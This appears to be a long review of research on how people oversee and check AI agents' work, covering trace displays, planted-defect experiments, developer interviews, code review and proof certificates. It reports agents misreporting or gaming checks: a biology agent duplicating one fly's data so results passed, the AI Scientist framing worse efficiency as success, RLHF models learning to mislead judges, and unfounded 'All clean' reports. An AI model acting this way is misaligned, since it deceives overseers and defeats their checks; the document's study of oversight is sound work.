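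The aquarium task shows how someone who reads the list of steps can still miss an error. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A log of actions may have no separate entry for an assumption like this.

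Unlike those participants, who were handling several tasks at once, the 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) worked with a coding agent on one task at a time. In each of six tasks, the agent wrote a Python function, and participants could hand it over only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Each participant received two correct functions, two with a defect that made the checks fail, and two with a defect that the checks missed.

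Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. It also rose with experience, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. They handed over 43 functions with the silent defect still in them, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of these (79%). Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. These ratings were most useful for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do. A delegator who knows they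 checked less carefully than usual therefore has a good reason to look again.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although practice may explain part of the gain. Their average confidence barely changed. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The samples are small and the tasks differed, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty.

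### Three ways to shorten a trace

Participants in the Magentic-UI study found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display is a short text that justifies the answer, with underlined names and actions that open screenshots.
- The specification display is a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

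The researchers built the displays by hand but kept the agent's mistakes in them. If the trace falsely recorded a requirement as met, the checklist also showed it as met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge finished answers. They could reply that an answer was right, that it was wrong, or that they had too little information. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "too little information" as correct.

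The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the number of errors caught divided by total review time, including time spent on correct answers.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Minutes per answer | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
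| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

People missed the fewest errors with the specification display, but they took longer with it, so they caught slightly more errors per hour with citations. Both rankings are uncertain because only three answers separate each display from the next, and each display was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

People's explanations for their mistakes are more useful than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps encourages this mistake. But people also struggled when they weren't shown the process. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification display, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Some people ranked the full Magentic-UI trace as the best aid to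 checking, but on average the group liked it least.

### Faster and surer, with no more errors caught

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist, the assumptions and the full trace in one display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI screen, and two answers in each set were wrong.

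The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings share one scale. For two separate sets of judgments,

*g* = [(*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*] × [1 − 3 / (4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9)].

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of judgments, and *s* is the standard deviation of the two sets combined. The last factor corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

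When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second gap is 0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.65. Because the new display was faster, *g* is −0.65.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
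| Seconds per answer, all answers | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Seconds per answer, errors caught | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence out of 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence out of 7, errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose by two judgments, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The published averages fit only if people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They also rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The new display therefore helped people accept correct answers but didn't help them find more errors.

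People caught 4.4 errors per hour with the new display and 4.2 with the old one, because the new display saved a little time. Of the answers they accepted, 31% were wrong with the new display and 33% with the old one. But with the new display, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was more than a point higher. The evidence for this false reassurance is fragile, because the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero and the estimate comes from comparing 11 missed errors with 11 others.

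Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, because a column of ticks is easy to see even when some are false. Participants also tended to check the parts of an answer where right and wrong were obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant accepted some answers because the plan, requirements and assumptions made sense.

### Rebuilding the pages behind an answer

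Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, which removes most of the trace instead of summarizing it and lets people work with the rest. In the web runs they labelled by hand, 297 of 1,177 steps (25%) and 211 of 497 page visits counted as evidence.

HANSEL finds these pages automatically:

1. It converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent saw, what it reasoned, what it did and the page's address.
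2. It groups consecutive steps on the same page.
3. It gives a language model the question, the answer and the grouped steps. The model picks the pages and passages that the answer rests on, leaving out abandoned plans, blocked pages and redirects.
4. It rebuilds each chosen page by replaying the agent's actions, and highlights the chosen passages in red.

HANSEL chose 227 pages, of which 182 were relevant (80.2% precision), and missed 29 other relevant pages (86.3% recall). The misses matter more to someone checking an answer, because a missing page may be the one with the mistake, while an extra page only wastes a minute. The model also sometimes highlighted its own reasoning as though it were text on the page. Human reviewers accepted 84% of the passages it chose.

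Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of which were wrong. For each answer they used either HANSEL or an ordinary display that showed the answer and links to the pages visited. Both gave access to the full list of steps. Participants had five minutes to submit the correct answer, so they had to correct errors as well as notice them.

In the 88 cases where participants submitted a correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. These averages exclude cases where participants quickly accepted a wrong answer or ran out of time, so a display that led people to make hasty mistakes could still look efficient. The exclusion made little difference here, since HANSEL saved an estimated 43 seconds in the correct cases and 45 in all 112.

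The evidence that HANSEL helps people find errors is much weaker. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence was higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82, and that difference was statistically significant.

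How people checked the agent's work may explain why confidence rose more than accuracy. With the ordinary display, they often repeated the search in their own browser, and made only 2 of their 42 correct checks without leaving the tool. With HANSEL, they made 23 of 46 without leaving it. Some participants used the rebuilt pages as a starting point for their own search, but others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps. HANSEL rebuilds only pages the agent visited, so if the agent never visited the website with the cheapest apartment, HANSEL can't show that page.

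### Measuring understanding instead

It is easier to test whether people understand a trace than whether they can find errors in it. *AgentGUI* describes a display that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office, with a feed of its actions, a timeline and its files. Eight people answered questions about two long runs, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. With this display they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing display. Part of the accuracy gap comes from one person who scored 50% with the existing display. Without that session, the average for that display would be about 84%.

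Participants knew from the questions what to look for and from the instructions where to find it. Someone can quickly find out how long an agent spent training a model and still not notice that it tested the model on the wrong data. The 38% saving in time is therefore good evidence that people can look things up faster, but it doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes.

The study of Atlas, the tree display that Suh and colleagues built, measured participants' impressions, not their accuracy. Participants had 20 minutes to review a run that had taken the agent well over an hour and produced about 170 items on average. With Atlas, their median workload rating was 8.8 out of 20, compared with 12.0 with the ordinary workspace, and all of them felt more confident about what to do next.

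The best sign that Atlas can expose an error comes from a week in which six participants used it for their own research. A chat summary led one of them to believe that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Because the tree was separate from the summary, the reader could compare the two.

### Supervising the run itself

A person who supervises an agent while it works may be able to prevent an error instead of finding it afterwards. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four supervision strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved.

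Agents took fewer problematic actions with strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not help people stop or correct such actions to the same degree once they were visible. The benefit seems to come more from steering the agent away from trouble than from making people better at spotting it. Whether participants intervened also depended on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for their judgment. No strategy was best on every rating.

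This is one reason to agree on a plan beforehand if the delegator will be away during the run. However, the delegator can't tell from an approved plan whether the agent carried out each step correctly, and most of the failures in the Magentic-UI study occurred in carrying out the steps.

### Earlier experiments on explanations

Researchers had found similar problems with AI systems that only gave advice. In a typical experiment, a system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a later review of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

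Later designs tried to make people think before accepting a system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs such as having people commit to their own answer before seeing the system's. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This is a strong reason not to treat high ratings for a display as evidence that it helps people find errors.

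*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) used difficult mazes to show that explanations can help when they make checking much easier than doing the task. HANSEL also makes checking easier, by sparing people the work of setting up a search again. Its results suggest that easier checking doesn't automatically lead people to catch more errors, because they can also use the time they save to finish sooner.

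Training can make errors harder to see. Developers often train models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers from models before and after such training. The trained models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems.

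Those models were small and are now outdated, so the figures don't apply to current agents. But the result supports the suspicion that training can reward agents for appearing to succeed. It also suggests a limit of experiments with planted defects, since training that favors convincing mistakes hasn't shaped the errors that researchers insert.

### How far to trust the results

In the experiments with known errors, people caught or fixed between 39% and 68% of them, depending on the task and the display. People at work would probably catch fewer, because participants knew their job was to judge the answer, and in the two experiments that tested a finished display, half of the answers were wrong. A delegator whose agent has been right twenty times in a row has much less reason to check carefully.

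The participants may also be unusually careful or skilled. The technology workers in the Magentic-UI studies had all used agents before. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of the 16 people recruited for a similar comparison said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand. But nobody in these experiments faced consequences from the results, and people may check more carefully when their own money or reputation is at stake.

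Most of the tasks were also short. Four or five minutes is enough to check the price of an aquarium pass, but reviewing a change to a payment system may take hours. None of the display comparisons measured how many errors people caught in reviews that long, where a good display should matter most.

The samples are far too small to show whether a display helps moderately. Suppose people catch a share *p*₁ of wrong answers with the old display and *p*₂ with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs about

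*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

judgments of wrong answers. The table starts from a catch rate of 55%, close to the 13 out of 24 in the Magentic-UI experiment, and assumes that each person judges two wrong answers with each display, as they did there.

| Catch rate with the new display | Judgments of wrong answers per display | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 373 | 187 |
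| 75% | 86 | 43 |
| 70% | 160 | 80 |

Detecting a moderate gain of 15 percentage points would therefore take about 80 people, nearly seven times as many as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had. With 24 wrong answers per display, they could have reliably detected only an increase from 54% to about 88% or more. Their result doesn't show that the new display fails to help, and neither does HANSEL's, which is based on 28 wrong answers per display. The formula treats every judgment as independent. A study may need somewhat fewer people if each person uses both displays, because differences between people partly cancel out, and it may need more if each person uses only one.

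A realistic error rate would add even more reviewing time. If half of the answers are wrong, comparing two displays with 160 judgments of wrong answers each takes 640 judgments, or about 43 hours at four minutes per judgment. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same study would need 3,200 judgments and about 213 hours.

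## Interviews and field studies of how people check agents

Participants in an experiment usually know they are expected to look for errors. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu instead asked 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day, how they supervise agents in their ordinary work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They reviewed the result afterwards, often with shortcuts.

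### Shortcuts in place of full review

Some developers agreed on a plan with the agent and later treated it as a description of the work. One said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does". The plan is an accurate description only if the agent follows it, and in the SWE-chat sessions agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average.

Other developers reviewed test results instead of code because it was quicker, although several recognized that this depends on how good the tests are. Many also skimmed the code. One glanced over the names and inputs of new functions, asked the agent about any that looked unnecessary, and checked that its changes matched its stated reasons. This can reveal changes that don't fit the agent's stated aim, but not whether that aim is mistaken.

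Developers tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least about. One, who had never used a particular software library, said they would usually have to trust the model. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." With so little experience of Go, this developer was in a poor position to judge the code. A third gave two agents the same task and trusted the answer more if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

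Full review is slow partly because developers are reading code they didn't write. One developer spent quite a while trying to understand the code just to change something like a font size. Developers also have to re-review the code after every correction, since the agent may have changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for a throwaway demonstration, but the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because people can't report errors they never noticed. The interviews also can't show how common each shortcut is. The researchers name five developers who relied on the plan, but even if the 17 interviewees had been a random sample, the true share could be from 10% to 56% (95% confidence interval). In fact, 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave agents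 small tasks. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, when agents were much less capable.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) conducted a larger survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code.

| What developers said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
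| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or checks | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

Few developers keep or check a record of what the agent did, and many approve its actions without much thought. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did so, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer can therefore review a diff carefully and still have approved a side effect that it doesn't show.

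Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The true share may be higher, since people like to appear careful even in an anonymous survey. Developers who reported "careful review" were also judging their own care. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a defect were almost as confident as people who fixed one.

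Online surveys also attract people who don't answer seriously. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, and dropped 251 because the respondents finished too quickly. One rejected submission had an answer that began, "A strong survey response would be:".

### Working code that its developer can't explain

Recordings avoid some of the problems of self-report. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the prompts and screens of ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application for golf competitions. The developers had up to two hours and 15 minutes, and could run the 136 tests at any time but couldn't see the test code. They then explained how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Three language models, which had access to the developer's code, gave marks out of 14 to the explanations of the first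 two tasks.

One developer passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, explaining, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. The other eight were either in the top half on both measures or the bottom half on both.

The developer who scored zero asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of prompts. The five developers with low understanding asked for such checks in 21.9% of their prompts, and the other five in 15.2%. Qiao and colleagues divided the developers into four groups by test results and understanding. The two groups that most often asked the agent to check spent the least time running tests themselves. This pattern is only suggestive, because two of the four groups contained just one person.

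The four developers who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of their time viewing source files. They spent about a quarter watching the agent work, and they tried out the running application more than the other groups did. They may have read code in the agent's edit previews, which the researchers counted separately, so this doesn't show that they understood code without reading it. But time spent in the files is evidently a poor measure of how well someone understands the result.

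### Auditing how an agent reached its answer

In some work the method matters as much as the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology lab that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. The team examines the agents' outputs, traces and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously.

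One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it duplicated the data from one fly with many measurements to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the results fell within the permitted range. The team noticed the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had produced the results.

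Suppose an agent is asked for the average speed of three flies but reports only the speed of the second. If the flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimeters per second, it reports 10, which is the correct average. If the speeds in the next experiment are 19, 10 and 25, it still reports 10, but the average is 18. The agent's method would pass a hidden test of the first result, but a scientist who reused it would get the wrong answer in the second experiment.

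Another error is almost impossible to see, even for somebody looking for it. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. As a quick check, the lead researcher looked at whether the fly's left and right legs moved alternately. That can catch a badly wrong analysis, but the legs would still alternate if the labels were off by one frame.

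This kind of auditing takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them all and check an answer of two city names.

For these reasons, Passi and Singh argue that a person can review an agent effectively only if they know what it can do and where it tends to fail, can see what it did, can control what it may do, and can step in before a mistake spreads. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts. An approval prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work, but a reviewer who can't tell what the agent has done won't know when to pause it.

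Such a reviewer may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect, and organizations that use agents to give reviewers time, training, access to logs, and the authority to stop an agent or demand a rerun. They also warn that a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise, because people stop expecting errors.

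The argument is a good explanation of why adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee a real check. But human review can still catch problems, since people with the right expertise and records found the fly shortcut. Those people were testing agents for research and had a reference answer, so they had more reason to check than most delegators, and more to check against. The cases can't be used to estimate how often agents take such shortcuts. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so its agreement with this argument isn't independent confirmation.

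### Who looks at a change before it is merged

Public repositories show how often changes are visibly reviewed, but not how carefully. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how often changes were visibly reviewed in each of 2,860 projects, then averaged the results across projects so that large ones wouldn't dominate.

| People who visibly reviewed a merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
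|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who used the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of changes without any human review is nearly the same for human-written and agent-written code. But somebody else helped to review or discuss 48.0% of all merged human-written changes, compared with only 25.4% of agent-written ones. The averages include the early months, when most agent-written changes went unreviewed.

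Developers seem to choose which of the agents' changes to review. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A change to a test may look less risky because it can't break the product directly. But developers who rely on passing tests instead of reading the code may be relying on tests that nobody has read.

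### What review is for

Whether a person needs to read the code depends partly on why they are reading it. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review, and had a language model label the arguments in a sample of 3,100. They then worked out by hand how the arguments fit together. The study describes what people who write about code review believe, not what happens in practice, and it probably overrepresents enthusiasts and companies with something to sell.

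Some of these writers see review mainly as a way to catch faults. Others value it because it spreads knowledge of the code and makes someone responsible for it. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". A practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) calls knowledge transfer the primary outcome of review.

A better test or an automated reviewer could in principle replace human review for catching faults, but even one that caught every fault wouldn't ensure that somebody understands the program. There is some evidence that reading the code helps with understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who reviewed each file an agent had changed understood the code better than people who accepted its edits automatically. But they still understood less on average than people who had worked with a chatbot, so reviewing didn't fully make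 up for handing the writing to an agent.

### Whether someone must read every line

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The developer does this because coworkers decide how to connect their own systems to the code, and rely on its developer to know exactly how it works. Others insist on reading all the code because agents' code looks polished, which can make reviewers less careful. Greg Foster of the code-review company Graphite, quoted by the software engineer Addy Osmani, calls it a huge risk to ship code that no human has read or understood.

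The main objection to reading all the code that agents write is its volume. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At 200 lines an hour, reading that much code would take 50 to 100 hours a week. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, wants reviewers to be more suspicious of generated code than of a colleague's, but also says that nobody can review more than 400 lines at once.

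People who would stop reading every line of code generally want humans to focus on something else instead. Another developer in the interviews would treat the code as a "complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers want. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong* puts a person in charge of the constraints, the acceptance criteria and the decision about what ships automatically. It quotes a developer who no longer reviews code but tests the software as a user ten times as much as before. Aviator sells tools to developers, so, like Graphite, it has a commercial interest in the question.

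*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the most radical proposal, that agents should review the code other agents write. Monperrus argues that if people must approve this code, the queue will grow until they approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

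Monperrus is probably right that compulsory review often becomes a formality. Developers admit to approving code they don't understand, and in experiments people miss many planted defects. The claim that agents can take over reviewing is less well supported. It relies partly on agents' scores on SWE-bench, but the maintainers in METR's study would have merged only about half of the agents' passing solutions. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. The paper has no new data on whether this would catch more faults than human review.

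Some of the disagreement is about different kinds of code. The developer who reads every line was talking about "serious software engineering", while another in the same study lets agents "run wild" on prototypes. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani argues that the amount of review should depend largely on how much harm a failure would do and how long the code will last. This rule doesn't settle what to do about code that is important, long-lived and too large to read. Answering that would require researchers to follow comparable teams, some that read everything and others that check only intent, tests and outcomes, and to measure the faults that reach users, the hours spent on review, and how well each team can still repair its program a year later.

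## Deliverables designed to be cheap to check

Reading everything an agent did often costs more than it saves. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the work is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss from a missed error and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose one task in five is wrong and a missed error costs the delegator 120 minutes.

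| Check | Cost in minutes | Chance of finding an error | Expected saving in minutes | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try out the result | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 120 = 19.2 | Yes |
| Read the trace | 30 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 120 = 21.6 | No |

Reading the trace finds more errors, but it saves time overall only if a missed error wastes more than 30/(0.2 × 0.9), or 167 minutes. It saves less after the quick check, because 84 of 100 tasks would pass that check and only 4 of those would be wrong. Reading the trace of a task that passed would save about 5 minutes on average, before subtracting the 30 minutes of reading. In a payment system where a missed error wastes a working week, it would save about 103 minutes.

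False alarms also take time. If a check rejects a tenth of the correct work, and each false alarm takes 30 minutes to sort out, that adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4 minutes per task.

A delegator can ask for work in a form that makes checks quicker or more likely to find errors, but usually can't change how much harm an error does.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

It can take hours to find a staff roster that respects everyone's contracts and holidays, but only minutes to check a finished one against the rules. That advantage disappears if the agent reports that no roster is possible, or that its roster is the cheapest possible, because then there is nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes how certificates solve this problem for solvers, the programs that search for such answers. One of Philipp's examples, restated as a roster for two receptionists,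 has four rules:

1. Ana or Ben works on Sunday.
2. If Ben works, Ana works.
3. If Ana works, Ben works.
4. Ana and Ben don't both work.

The certificate has two steps. Step 1 is that Ana must work, and it cites rules 1 and 2, because without Ana rule 1 requires Ben, and rule 2 then requires Ana. Step 2 is that no roster is possible, and it cites step 1 and rules 3 and 4, because if Ana works, rule 3 requires Ben to work, which rule 4 forbids. A checker only has to follow the citations, without searching for anything, so it can be a program small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

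Proof-carrying code uses the same division of labor for programs from untrusted sources. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had an operating system accept small programs for filtering network traffic only if each came with a proof that it was safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the procedure:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
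2. The program's author derives a logical formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The receiver derives the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.

Each traffic filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. The receiver has to trust only the policy and a simple checking program, not the author. If someone alters the code or the proof, the check normally fails, and any altered program that still passes is also safe. The main difficulty in 1996 was producing the proofs.

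Agents have made it much less work to produce software with machine-checked proofs. In Philipp (2026), *The Prover Is the Judge*, agents wrote security software, and a prover established 49,280 separate statements about it. For one encryption module, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of work by a junior developer. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving from this single comparison. Most of the proofs show only that the software avoids certain run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory, not that it computes the right results.

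*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes extending the idea to agents' actions. An agent would attach a short certificate showing that an action obeys an agreed policy, and the receiver could check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

### What a proof leaves to people

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the core of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, "only checks proofs, not statements". The researchers used Claude Code to help write the proofs and checked for themselves that the formal statements matched their original results. If the hotel's agent wrote "more than seven nights" into its specification, it could prove its faulty discount code correct.

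Two faults in Philipp's security software survived in this way. An agent swapped two fields when deriving encryption keys for a remote login program. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so the prover accepted everything. When the software was tested against an independent program, the initial connection succeeded but the first encrypted message failed. In the encryption module, a routine was correct for the smallest setting but wrong for larger ones, and the fault appeared only when the routine was checked against published test values for those larger settings.

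A formal statement can also be true but useless. For example, a promise to guests who stay both under three nights and over seven is true whatever it offers, because no such guests exist. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including statements whose conditions can never be met. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) used five checks for shortcuts and changed statements, along with a mathematical review of what the statements meant.

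Human review reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The benchmark in *AxDafny* (2026) has 250 programming problems with formal specifications. After people had reviewed the specifications, a language model flagged 14 of them (5.6%) for not matching the programming problem, and the researchers revised all 14.

Specifications for real software can also be long. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a median specification length of 16 lines in a collection that includes many textbook programs, and 117 lines in one based on changes to real projects. Even at the 200 lines an hour suggested for ordinary code, reading 117 lines takes 35 minutes, and many delegators can't read formal logic at all.

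They can check examples instead. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has agents turn ordinary descriptions into formal specifications, then runs those specifications on hidden test cases. This caught errors that a model judge missed, according to *AfterVibe* (2026). The hotel manager can see that $700 is the wrong price for seven nights without understanding the specification that produced it.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

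Most agent work comes without a proof, but a report can still make each claim easy to look up. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the version it applies to, the conditions of the check, the record behind it and anything still unverified. A reviewer can then ask whether the record supports the claim, belongs to the right version and covers the conditions that matter. For an explanation of a fault, the reviewer should also ask what rules out other causes.

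If the "All clean" formatting report had placed its evidence beside the claim, readers would have seen that the only support was a line showing that a check had run. Ideally, the harness should copy in the output so that the agent can't misquote it. The benefit to people is still unmeasured. Yang and colleagues present their proposals as untested, and Xu and colleagues found that adding evidence to reports helped language models answer prepared questions. The design also fails when the record is genuine but too narrow to support the claim, and it doesn't reveal events that the report omits.

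Research reports need a more elaborate version because a conclusion may combine several sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents store a graph with the report. The graph would link source excerpts to reasoning steps, and those steps to claims. Each link would be labelled as support, contradiction, refinement or prerequisite.

The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers, illustrates why deliverables need to be easy to check. It was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method used 23% more operations and took 18% longer, but its paper presented better accuracy as improved efficiency. Evaluators spent hours examining code and logs to discover this. A log can show which experiment ran, but not why the agent treated the result as a success.

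Rasheed and colleagues call a system auditable if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them. They propose four measures, shown here with invented figures for the hotel manager's report on weekly discounts.

| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources | 8 of 10 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 9 of 12 |
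| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses | 1 of 4 |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 4 minutes |

Checking all ten claims would take 40 minutes. With the earlier error rate and loss, even a perfect check would save only 24 minutes, so the manager should check just the claims the decision depends on.

Rasheed and colleagues make a good case for measuring audit effort, but they did not test whether people catch more errors with such a graph. A model that draws the links and judges the support can get both wrong. An agent can also raise its coverage by leaving out claims it can't trace, including important ones.

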